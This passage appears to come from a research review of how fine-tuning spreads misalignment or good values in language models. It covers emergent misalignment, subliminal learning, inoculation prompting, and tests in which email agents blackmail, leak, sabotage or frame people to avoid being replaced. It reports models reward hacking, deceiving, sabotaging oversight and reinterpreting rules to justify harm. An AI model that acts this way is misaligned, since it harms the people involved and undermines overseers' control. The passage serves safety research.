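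The effect appeared in GPT-4o. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion weights, and the large Qwen3 showed it in both training runs, while three others showed it in one of two. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that a model needs more than 200 billion weights to be consistently affected. That may be true of insecure code with their training settings, but it isn't a general rule. According to Nature Asia, the models affected in the original study included a Qwen2.5 coding model with 32 billion weights, and training on other data can misalign much smaller models.

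### Bad advice

Insecure code is awkward for studying how narrow fine-tuning spreads, partly because models trained on it tend to answer ordinary questions with code. Turner and colleagues (2025) built three cleaner datasets, one each for bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. In one example, a beginner asks which skateboarding trick to try first, and the assistant recommends jumping down stairs without protective gear. Models trained on these datasets become misaligned more often than models trained on insecure code, and they stay more coherent.

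The format of the training data may be part of the reason. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as Python functions that returned the same advice. Format changes like this cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. Most test questions ask for advice or opinions, so training data written as advice resembles them more than code does.

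Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, caused emergent misalignment. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested a bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the normal one, so emergent misalignment can't simply be the loss of earlier safety training.

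Reinforcement learning also produced the effect when Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers in a narrow subject. Because a reward carries far less information than a written example, they take the result as a sign that the model could already produce the broad behaviour easily, which fits the selection view.

Less artificial training had milder effects. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for cheating on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. Fine-tuning on poor answers written by people caused broad misalignment only if the model had also become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned before the training.

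### Old bird names and number sequences

The effects of fine-tuning can also spread in ways unrelated to harm. In "Weird Generalization", Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 obsolete names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). The model then behaved more generally as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Marks and colleagues mention that it said the United States had 38 states. The country had 26 states in 1838 and reached 38 only in 1876, so the model had picked up a rough period rather than the date of the book. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was much weaker in open models, and that mixing in modern bird names can make a model tie the nineteenth-century persona to a cue in the prompt.

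Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, passes a trait from one model to another through training data that appears unrelated to the trait. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any response that wasn't in the required format, which removed 23% to 38% of the data according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). A "student" model trained on the remaining lists acquired the preference for owls. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) follows the same procedure and uses 10,000 filtered lists for each student.

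Teacher and student must start from the same weights. A short calculation suggests why. Let the student have weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where the small change $\Delta$ produces the trait. On the number prompts, their outputs differ by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how each output responds to each weight. One small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by $s = \eta J^{\top} J \Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

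$$\Delta^{\top} s = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student with different starting weights, because the teacher's weight change need not have the same effect when applied to that student's weights.

The calculation doesn't prove that the trait will appear, since the student may move only slightly in the relevant direction. It also assumes that the trait is in the teacher's weights, but in most experiments the trait comes from a prompt. Researchers have proposed several other mechanisms, and some argue that the effect is an artefact of using LoRA instead of training all the weights.

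A student model can also pick up traits related to its teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studied 30 favourite colours and found that a teacher's preference for one colour often made the student more likely to name similar colours. A developer who trains one model on another's output can't rule out an unwanted trait just by reading the data.

### Inoculation prompting

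The security-class control suggests that developers could limit spread by deliberately adding requests for insecure code to the training data, so that the code is a normal response. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Inoculation Prompting*. They began every training example with a short instruction asking for the unwanted trait, then removed the instruction when they tested the model.

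In a simple experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on school mathematics solutions written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without any added instruction, the model carried both habits over to other questions. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, but often still in capitals. When the prompts instead had an instruction about capitals, it later answered without capitals, but often still in Spanish.

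The training loss helps to explain this. If a model gives the correct token probability $p$, the loss $-\log p$ pushes up that token's score with a strength of $1-p$. Suppose the model starts a reply in Spanish 1% of the time after an ordinary prompt and 95% of the time after the instruction. Adding the instruction then reduces the push towards Spanish from 0.99 to 0.05. The push towards capitals stays strong because the instruction doesn't mention them.

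Tan and colleagues tried the method on three kinds of data that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting the grading method) and, surprisingly, harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. A single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced broad misalignment in all three cases, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the rate of misalignment on GPT-4.1-mini fell from about 20% to 3%.

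The instruction has to describe the trait. Telling the model that its code often contains a subtle error worked, but a similar sentence that didn't mention errors did not. In another test, the team first taught a model that a character called Alice writes in capitals. An instruction that relied on this association worked as an inoculation only after that training, so the effect of an instruction depends on what the model associates with its words.

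Two nearly identical datasets can have very different effects because training changes the model according to the gap between its prediction and the target, and a few words in the prompt can close most of that gap.

Inoculation may not remove the behaviour completely. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment, so some of the misalignment may remain and appear only when a prompt resembles the training prompts.

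### Training a model against its own beliefs

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, asked whether false answers with no harmful content could cause misalignment. They had a Qwen3.6 model with 27 billion weights write wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, then rewrite them to be more and more wrong. Another model sorted the answers into five levels by how wrong they were. For one mathematics problem whose correct answer was 108, a level-one solution gave 110 and a level-five solution gave 240.

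Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then fine-tuned a separate copy of the Qwen model on each level. Misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% for the mildest mathematics errors to over 60% for the worst, with little loss of general ability. Training on correct answers had no such effect. In all four subjects, misalignment was higher when the original model had given the false answers a lower probability. After training, the models gave false answers in free-form responses but still gave the true ones a higher probability in multiple-choice questions. The researchers think this inconsistency causes the misalignment.

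The experiment can't separate disbelief from wrongness, because the more wrong an answer is, the less likely the speaker is to believe it. Someone who says that the Eiffel Tower floats in the Gulf of Mexico, as one level-five answer does, is either joking or lying. The character view would therefore predict the same pattern. Wang and colleagues also found a slightly different pattern, in which subtly wrong advice caused a little more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. That may be partly because their grading excluded absurd answers as incoherent.

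A second experiment kept each false fact the same and varied how the training data presented it. The team chose 12 facts about recent events and created two sets of false answers for each. For one set, they told the model writing the answers to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false. For the other, they described a coherent world in which the false fact was true. They removed these instructions before training on the answers. Training on the coherent-world answers caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. It also left the trained model with less internal preference for the truth, as measured by a simple classifier trained to detect truthfulness from the model's activations.

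This is better evidence for their explanation, but subliminal learning is another possible one. The team fine-tuned the model on answers it had written itself, in one case under instructions to deceive, and some trace of those instructions could have survived in the text. Training on answers written by an unrelated model would help to distinguish the two explanations.

Whichever explanation is right, updating a model's knowledge can do damage that is easy to miss. A safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, and persona vectors didn't predict which of the two versions would do more damage. A developer who checks only that the model now states the new fact would miss the difference between them.

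### Predicting the spread

Most of these effects surprised the people who found them. In November 2026, Mukherjee and colleagues reported that the amount of spread often follows a simple rule. They trained five open models with 7 to 14 billion weights on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, then measured how often the models gave such answers there and in other domains. Let $p_{\text{in}}$ be the rate in the training domain and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate in another one. Then

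$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit transform that also straightens the relation between classifiers' accuracies. The intercept $\alpha$ and slope $\beta$ depend on the pair of domains. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted one line to all five models, it explained at least 90% of the variance ($R^2 \ge 0.9$) in each of the 14 domain pairs in their main comparison.

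Predicting a model that wasn't used to fit the line is harder. With one model left out at a time, the median $R^2$ was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe answers, and the typical error was about 10 percentage points for both. In 7 of 50 tests on unsafe answers, the line did worse than guessing the left-out model's average. The rule also can't predict spread between a new pair of domains until someone has measured it in other models.

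Common ways of restraining training hardly changed the slope. Using LoRA or varying weight decay (a penalty on large weights) shifted it by at most 0.13. They reduced spread mainly because the model learned less of the trained behaviour, which moved it down the same line.

The choice of layers mattered more. A network processes text through a stack of layers, and Mukherjee and colleagues tried training only three consecutive ones. For spread from medical to do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three.

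For example, suppose $\alpha = 0$ and the model gives unsafe answers to 90% of medical questions. The probit of 90% is about 1.28. A slope of 0.63 turns this into 0.81, or an unsafe rate of 79% on do-it-yourself questions. A slope of 0.37 gives 0.47, or 68%.

The zero intercept is an assumption, and it can't hold in general. At a medical rate of 10%, it would predict rates of 21% and 32% on do-it-yourself questions, with the higher rate coming from the shallower slope. The model would then misbehave more outside its training domain than inside it. Mukherjee and colleagues avoided this problem by directly comparing pairs of runs that had nearly the same rate in the training domain. Where that rate was at least 50%, training the last layers gave a lower rate elsewhere in 94% of comparisons, with a median difference of 28 points. At low rates, the difference was often close to zero.

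Sycophancy was an exception, occurring at about the same rate inside and outside the training domain, whichever layers were trained. This may be because agreeing with the user is the same habit in law as in medicine, so there is hardly any domain-specific version for the model to learn.

A negative intercept may also explain a result that seems to conflict with the rule. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models learned to write insecure code before they became detectably misaligned, so stopping training early kept 93% of the coding skill on average without detectable misalignment. With a slope of 0.63 and an invented intercept of −1.5, as the rate in the training domain rose from 50% to 90% to 99%, the rate elsewhere would rise from 7% to 24% to 49%. Most of the spread would come late, even though the two rates stayed on the same line throughout. The early checkpoints may also have been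 slightly misaligned, since Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as safe if it did not differ statistically significantly from its copy trained on secure code.

Li and colleagues predicted which prompts would bring out harmful answers, whereas a probit line predicts an average over a domain. They ran the original model on the fine-tuning prompts and averaged the activations, then measured how far each of 822 test prompts' activations were from that average. The closer prompts got more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, similarly found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores after it.

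The correlation is probably weaker for individual prompts, because Li and colleagues averaged the results over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported results from the layer that worked best. With the advice datasets, the closest prompts also tended to be the most open-ended, and open-ended prompts leave more room for a harmful answer. But they found no such link for insecure code, so open-endedness can't explain the whole result.

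All these predictions depend on how researchers measure misalignment. Mukherjee and colleagues judged about 547,000 answers with two rubrics. They classed 25.4% as unsafe with their own rubric, but only 4.3% as misaligned with the one from Betley and colleagues. The straight-line relation held under both, but a developer deciding whether to release a model would care about the rate itself.

A single overall rate of misalignment also doesn't show which kinds have appeared. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested each resulting model for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in which behaviours had increased. But the team trained each model on each dataset only once, and Schreiber and Goldstein's results show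 that a second run can turn out differently.

### Competing explanations

One explanation, the character view, is that training examples are evidence about who the assistant is. This accounts well for the security-class control, and it also covers the bird names, where no harm is involved. Wang and colleagues found supporting evidence inside GPT-4o, where a "toxic persona" feature was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening the feature made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. Some of their reasoning models also referred to a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the source of similar features in open models and found stories about villains and domination.

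Li and colleagues reject this explanation. They found that a model's harmful answers were strongly related to distance from the fine-tuning data after fine-tuning, but not when the model was simply prompted to be evil. This is good evidence against a complete switch to an evil character, but weaker evidence against the version that Marks and colleagues defend, in which training shifts the probabilities of many characters and each prompt shifts them again. However, that version is so flexible that it would have been hard to use it to predict the distance effect in advance.

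Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue instead that training reaches the broad behaviour more easily than the narrow one. Suppose a model's tendency to give harmful advice is the sum of a general weight $g$, which applies to every question, and a medical weight $m$, which applies only to medical ones. Training on bad medical advice requires $g + m = 1$. If training also keeps $g^2 + m^2$ as small as possible, the solution is $g = m = \tfrac{1}{2}$, so the model has half the tendency on non-medical questions. Adding good answers to non-medical questions to the training data would force $g$ to 0 and $m$ to 1.

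This account explains why a model doesn't learn the narrow lesson its developers intended. It can also explain inoculation, because a model that already follows instructions needs little change to write insecure code on request. But the sum greatly simplifies a large network. Changing the explicit penalty on large weights hardly affected the slopes that Mukherjee and colleagues measured, so any preference for the broad solution must come mainly from something else. The account also needs a way to tell which solution is simpler before seeing what the model learns. Without one, it would have been hard to predict that a model trained to use old names for birds would act as if it lived in the nineteenth century.

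A third explanation is that different kinds of harmful advice share directions in a model's activations. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues compared models trained on the three bad-advice datasets and found that the direction separating misaligned answers from aligned ones was very similar in each, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. If harmful medical and financial advice depend on the same direction, training that strengthens it for one will also affect the other.

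Li and colleagues showed that this doesn't hold for every dataset. In an Olmo model, the directions from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of about zero, and removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. Nadaf's persona subspace, by contrast, covered both code and the other subjects. But Nadaf's subspace came from a model before harmful training, while Li and colleagues compared the answers of models after it.

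A shared direction is also compatible with either of the other explanations, since it could represent a type of character or be what makes the broad solution easy to learn. Domingues and colleagues observe that each explanation rests on a different combination of models, data and training methods, so no one has yet tested them against each other. The evidence that intent matters currently favours the character view, but that view does little to predict how far a given lesson will spread, so developers have to rely on measurements such as the probit line and the distance from the training data.

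## Whether intended values carry over to unseen situations

Developers need good behaviour to spread beyond the training examples as readily as bad behaviour sometimes does. Much of the evidence on whether they can achieve this comes from one kind of test, in which a model trained mostly on conversations handles a company's email on its own.

### An email agent that learns it will be replaced

In 2025, Anthropic published a study of agentic misalignment, its term for an AI agent taking harmful actions to preserve itself or protect its goals. In one fictional scenario, an agent instructed to serve American interests reads in company emails that an employee called Kyle plans to wipe it and is having an affair. Models that chose blackmail often reasoned that threatening Kyle was an ethical grey area, but that being shut down would permanently end their ability to pursue their goal. Other scenarios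 give the agent a chance to leak company secrets, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and models from across the industry sometimes took such opportunities.

The test is a good measure of whether intended values carry over to unseen situations because it is very different from ordinary safety training. The agent uses tools, has to notice the opportunity on its own, and can behave well only by accepting its own replacement.

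### Training on answers and training on reasons

When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all of its safety data consisted of conversations without tools. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe the company's attempts to fix the resulting misaligned behaviour. They first had Claude invent thousands of scenarios similar to the test, then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on transcripts in which the assistant did not misbehave. The table gives the average rate of misaligned actions across the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests.

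| Data used to fine-tune Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, assistant declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, assistant declines and discusses its ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more scenarios | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The first remedy had surprisingly little effect, given that all of its roughly 10,000 transcripts showed the right decision in a nearly identical situation. This may be partly because the model already tended to write such responses. It declined the bait 78% of the time before this training, and a model changes only slightly when trained on text that it was already likely to produce.

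Kutasov and colleagues built the better dataset by sampling responses with an extra instruction, for example to be open about uncertainty and deeply opposed to deception, and then removing the instruction before training. The assistant declined in both datasets, but it spent more of its answer explaining why in the better one. The researchers conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The comparison supports this, but responses written under an instruction are also further from the model's defaults, which by itself makes training on them stronger. One of their variants also suggests this effect, since training lowered misalignment further when they put an instruction to be ruthless in front of highly aligned responses, the reverse of inoculation prompting.

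The result from the advice data is more impressive because that data is so different from the test. In one transcript, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to disrupt more than 10% of network capacity without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold and suggests letting the system take easily reversible measures by itself, while a person approves anything that could seriously interrupt service. The user faces the dilemma, and the assistant has nothing to gain or lose. Training on such conversations still worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios in which the assistant itself faced temptation.

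The quality of the answers mattered more than the quality of the questions. Claude drafted each response, then rewrote it using the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how it wants Claude to think and behave. Without this rewriting step, the misalignment rate was 19%, barely better than with no training. Without a similar step that improved the users' questions, the rate rose only to 2%. Rewriting may have changed the advice as well as the reasons for it, so removing that step doesn't isolate the effect of reasons as well as the scenario comparison does.

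Training on the test-like scenarios lowered the blackmail rate but did not lower misalignment in a separate automated audit, on which the advice-trained model did best. Anthropic trained its released Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios. That model almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5. The two models differ in other ways, but a developer still should not rely on a test that resembles the training data.

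### Constitution documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to teach the constitution more directly with synthetic document fine-tuning, training on machine-written documents before the model learns to chat. Some were articles, podcast transcripts and essays about the constitution. Others were stories about AIs that behave admirably, including about 12,000 in which a character sets healthy boundaries or stays calm in a difficult conversation. The stories did not target blackmail.

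Training on a large set of constitution documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is higher than in the table because these models had only light chat training and the figure covers blackmail alone. A rate of 19% would be unacceptable in a product, but the rate was still falling as the team added documents, up to about 350 million tokens. Models learned the contents of the constitution better from documents than from the same material rewritten as questions and answers.

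The gains persisted through reinforcement learning. Researchers trained four versions of a smaller Claude model in environments that reward harmless behaviour. Three of the versions had already been trained on the constitution documents, and they stayed ahead of the fourth throughout. This reinforcement learning rewarded behaviour that the documents also encourage, so the result doesn't show what happens when later training rewards something else.

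Even variety that looked irrelevant helped. Reinforcement learning improved the email-agent scores faster when the team added tool descriptions to ordinary harmful chat requests and made the accompanying instructions more varied, although the tools were never useful for the requests.

### Reverting to the pretraining prior

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the original blackmail. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded it, or training for other abilities might have generalised badly. They favour the third explanation, in which so little of the safety training covered agents that the model fell back on its default behaviour from pretraining. On this account, the model treats the emails as the opening of a dramatic story about an AI and continues it the way such stories usually go.

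In a name-swap experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 was much less likely to sabotage cancer research when the scenario called the AI Claude than when it used another name, though the rate was still quite high. Safety training had apparently tied good behaviour partly to the Claude character, as the persona selection model would predict. Training on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misalignment, even though the later chat data was unchanged.

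The stories about kind AIs are weaker evidence than they seem, because they might reduce blackmail even if a badly designed reward had caused it. The team also argues that reinforcement learning can't have been the cause, because misalignment kept falling while it ran. But that experiment used only environments aimed at harmlessness, so it is good evidence that safety training wasn't rewarding blackmail, but little evidence about training for coding or mathematics. I think thin coverage is the most likely of the three explanations, mainly because small additions to the safety data helped so much, but the experiments haven't ruled out the second.

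### Two values from the same fine-tuning

If safety data can't cover every situation, developers need some control over how a model behaves in the situations it leaves out. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train a pretrained model on documents about its model spec (a written description of intended behaviour), then fine-tune it on demonstrations.

The simplest experiment used two specs that both favour cream cheese over Brie, one because the model values affordable things and the other because it values American ones. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were each trained on documents about a different spec, then fine-tuned identically on conversations that expressed the cheese preferences. Afterwards, the copy trained on the affordability spec preferred cheaper options in art, fashion and transport, while the other gave more pro-American answers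 about economics and culture.

This fits the character view's use of Bayes' rule. Both values predict the same taste in cheese, so the conversations aren't evidence for one over the other. The documents determine which value the model adopts because they set the prior odds. The fine-tuning still helps, since copies given the documents but not trained on the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly.

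The second experiment used the email-agent test. Its spec explained how fear of termination can distort judgement and why reasoning that the ends justify the means often fails, and it drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning data contained only single questions and answers, some with written reasoning. The table gives the average misalignment rates.

| Training | Qwen2.5 (32 billion weights) | Qwen3 (32 billion weights) |
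|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The documents made a large difference to Qwen2.5 and a modest one to Qwen3, which fine-tuning alone had already improved greatly. With up to 80,000 fine-tuning examples, Qwen3 scored almost zero with or without the documents. Li and colleagues concede that their method might therefore add little when developers can train extensively on reasoning, though a test can't show which version is better when both score near zero. The documents clearly helped when there was less data. With them, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer fine-tuning examples to reach the same result.

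The spec addressed self-preservation, the motive that the test exploits. The experiment therefore shows that a principle can carry over from documents and conversations to an agent's actions, but not that a spec about something else, such as honesty, would prevent blackmail.

### Rules and explained values

A developer who writes a spec has to decide how much to explain the reasons for its rules. Some people expect explanations to help because a model that knows why a rule exists can work out what to do in cases the rule doesn't cover. Others expect detailed rules to work better, since values are vague enough to justify almost anything.

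Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five core rules. One only stated the rules, another also explained the values behind them, and a third replaced the explanations with the same amount of text adding more specific rules. Both longer specs reduced misalignment, but explanations were better than extra rules at preventing models from reinterpreting their safety rules to justify harmful actions. With only the core rules, this happened in 20% of cases for Qwen2.5 and 6% for Qwen3. Extra rules reduced the rates to 12% and 2%, and explanations reduced them to 2% and 0%.

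In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found that giving a model reasons for its rules made little difference on most tests. They used documents, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train three copies of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, each on a different version of a constitution with five rules. The first version gave no reasons, the second said the rules bind the model because the constitution assigns them, and the third derived the other rules from loyalty to America. In tests of agentic misalignment, the models trained on the first two versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model, and the model trained on the third did so about as often as the original.

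The team then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. All three learned to answer them, and they argued at about the same rate that their rules didn't apply. One described a shiv, an improvised knife, as "just a small weapon".

The results may differ because the studies used different kinds of reasons. In the American constitution, the model avoids harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. A model could accept that and still conclude that a particular harmful answer would not damage America. Li and colleagues' explanations were longer and dealt with the rules themselves. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one model per constitution, so they could have missed a moderate difference. Their reinforcement learning directly rewarded breaking a rule, which Li and colleagues did not test. The evidence so far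 slightly favours explaining rules.

### Stories about AI in the pretraining data

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) directly tested the idea that models learn from stories about AI. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, varying only what the corpus contained about AI, and measured alignment with questions that describe a scenario and offer two actions. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own.

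A model pretrained on an ordinary corpus chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI lowered this rate to 31%. Adding documents about AIs that behave well, at about 1% of the training data, lowered it to 9%, while adding documents about AIs that behave badly raised it to 51%. The benefit lasted through supervised fine-tuning and DPO. After that training, when a prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on the ordinary corpus. Adding the documents about well-behaved AIs only near the end of pretraining worked almost as well.

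Guessing would give 50% on these questions, so the ordinary model's 45% is weak evidence that web text had given it a harmful character. The filtered model's lower rate is better evidence that text about AI affects behaviour. Much of the test was also close to the training data, because for each of 2,671 questions the team had generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI faced a similar scenario and chose well. But the improvement was just as large, from 40% to 6%, on 1,503 questions with no such documents.

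OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested how far this generalizes in a stronger model. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, and made three copies. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs, another on documents about badly behaved AIs, and the third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning problems, with no safety training.

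On the two-option questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than in the original study. On most of the chat tests, the copy given text about good AIs did no better than the copy given text about bad ones, and it did worse on one benchmark of concern for human welfare. The three copies' average scores did not differ significantly on the agent tests, which measured secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks.

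### Why the results differ

The studies differ in what their documents described, what training followed and what the tests measured.

| Study | Documents | Training afterwards | Where the documents helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution, and stories of admirable AIs | General chat data, then RL for harmlessness in one experiment | Blackmail and an automated audit |
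| Li and colleagues | A spec that covers self-preservation | Conversations that follow the spec | Email-agent tests |
| Tice and colleagues | Various AIs choosing well in set scenarios | Chat data with safety examples, then DPO | Two-option questions |
| OpenAI | The same documents as Tice and colleagues | Reasoning SFT and RLVR, no safety training | Two-option questions and one blackmail test |

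The absence of safety training probably matters most. Li and colleagues found that documents without matching demonstrations had far less effect than the two together, and OpenAI tested only documents, the weaker half of the method. The researchers had a good reason to leave out safety training, since it could have hidden the documents' own effect. But its absence can't be the full explanation, because Kutasov and colleagues got a large fall in blackmail from documents followed by general chat data that contained only a little safety material.

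The content of the documents may account for some of the rest. In one of Tice and colleagues' documents, a monitoring system called Astra reviews another AI's code and reports honestly. This would change how a chatbot treats its users only if the model took Astra's behaviour as evidence about itself. Kutasov and colleagues' documents often named Claude and described its whole character rather than a single choice. A lack of reasons is a less likely explanation, because the Astra document also explains why the AI rejected the worse option.

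Later training could also have masked the effect. In OpenAI's study, scores on every chat test except blackmail rose during reinforcement learning, regardless of what each copy of the model had previously been trained on. The mathematics and coding problems therefore changed the scores more than the documents did. Kutasov and colleagues did not report a comparable run on such problems.

The tests overlap very little, and where they do, the results are closer than the headlines suggest. On OpenAI's blackmail test, the copy that had read about good AIs did best, followed by the copy that had read about bad AIs and then the third copy. Many of OpenAI's agent tests checked for cheating, and Kutasov and colleagues explicitly do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

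On several tests, documents about badly behaved AIs helped as much as documents about good ones, which none of these explanations easily accounts for. OpenAI suggests that both kinds make alignment failures more salient to the model, so that it learns good behaviour faster. If so, the subject of the documents matters more than whether the AIs in them behave well, which would count against the idea that models imitate the AIs they read about. A useful next experiment would be to use the constitution documents in OpenAI's training, once with and once without demonstrations of good behaviour.

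### Later replications

The advice result has held up outside Anthropic. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) applied similar methods to Gemini 3 Flash. Fine-tuning on advice conversations improved the model's results to some degree on all four safety tests, including agentic misalignment and a test in which a simulated therapy client tries to get the model to confirm a delusion. Fine-tuning on synthetic documents improved results on most of the tests, but the team spent weeks getting no benefit from it.

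Fine-tuning data can easily teach the wrong lesson. A model trained to ask for clarification when a request is vague also asked for clarification about 1 + 1. Each training example was reasonable, but too few of them showed cases where the right response was to answer. Some training also made the model worse at using tools. This can make test results misleading, because an agent that can't send an email may be scored as refusing to.

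In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) added a control that the earlier studies lacked. They had Claude Opus 5 write two sets of about 18,000 advice conversations and stories, using nearly the same procedure. One set drew on Claude's constitution and the other on a handbook about careful work that contained no ethical values. They then trained a small set of added weights on each. In a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, the constitution set almost eliminated leaking in the email-agent test. The handbook set made the model easier to trick into harmful answers, so training on careful, well-written text can't by itself explain the constitution set's benefit. Effects in three other model families were smaller and more variable. The most effective version, which subtracted the handbook weights from the constitution weights, also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 10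 to 18 percentage points.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated both of Li and colleagues' experiments. The email-agent result held. In their own training runs on Qwen2.5, misalignment was 6% with the spec documents and 44% without them. The cheese result was less reliable. Across six models and two values, following the documents with cheese fine-tuning clearly increased the documents' effect in six of the twelve cases and marginally increased it in one. In the other five, the difference was indistinguishable from zero. In three models, documents about American values worked better without the cheese conversations.

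The main experiment used an invented world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a fair but costly charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. The researchers trained a model with about 110 billion weights on documents about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both policies gave the same answer. In later cases where the policies gave different answers, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the researchers changed 164 of the examples to favour the cheapest crew, it followed the charter only 13% of the time.

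Under Bayes' rule, this is less surprising than it seems from the raw numbers. The other 8,028 examples fit both policies, so they can't shift the odds. If each of the 164 were only 1.1 times as probable under the cheap policy as under the charter, together they would multiply the odds in favour of the cheap policy by about 6 million. Documents can settle what the demonstrations leave open, but they have little effect when the demonstrations consistently favour a different policy. Real training data contain many accidental patterns of this kind, so the result is a serious warning to developers.

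The same problem appeared to a lesser degree in the email-agent test. When 2% of the fine-tuning examples opposed the spec, misalignment rose from 6% to 31% with the documents and from 44% to 65% without them.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether a model would follow rules that it had only read about. The fine-tuning examples involved only five of the charter's seven clauses. Reading about the charter raised the largest model's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%. The gain was smaller when the documents described those two clauses in general terms instead of giving worked examples. The team calls this weak generalisation, which is fair for a safety method. But the clauses were arbitrary (one gave a run to the crew with the fewest runs that year), and nobody could infer one from the others. Real values such as honesty and kindness occur together in much human writing, so they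 may spread further than invented ones.

In conversation, the model that chose the cheapest crews was almost indistinguishable from the one that followed the charter. Its answers described the clauses correctly and favoured rules over profit. Google DeepMind similarly found that models could list their intended traits before they reliably acted on them. Asking a model about its values is therefore a poor way to check whether training has worked.

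Developers can also aim for broad values without relying on documents. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic situations improved results on dozens of benchmarks, including outside the training domains. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search for ways to improve an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. The best method used just over 2,000 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. Small datasets can evidently have broad effects in large models too, at least on the benchmarks developers use.

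### Whether models recognise the test

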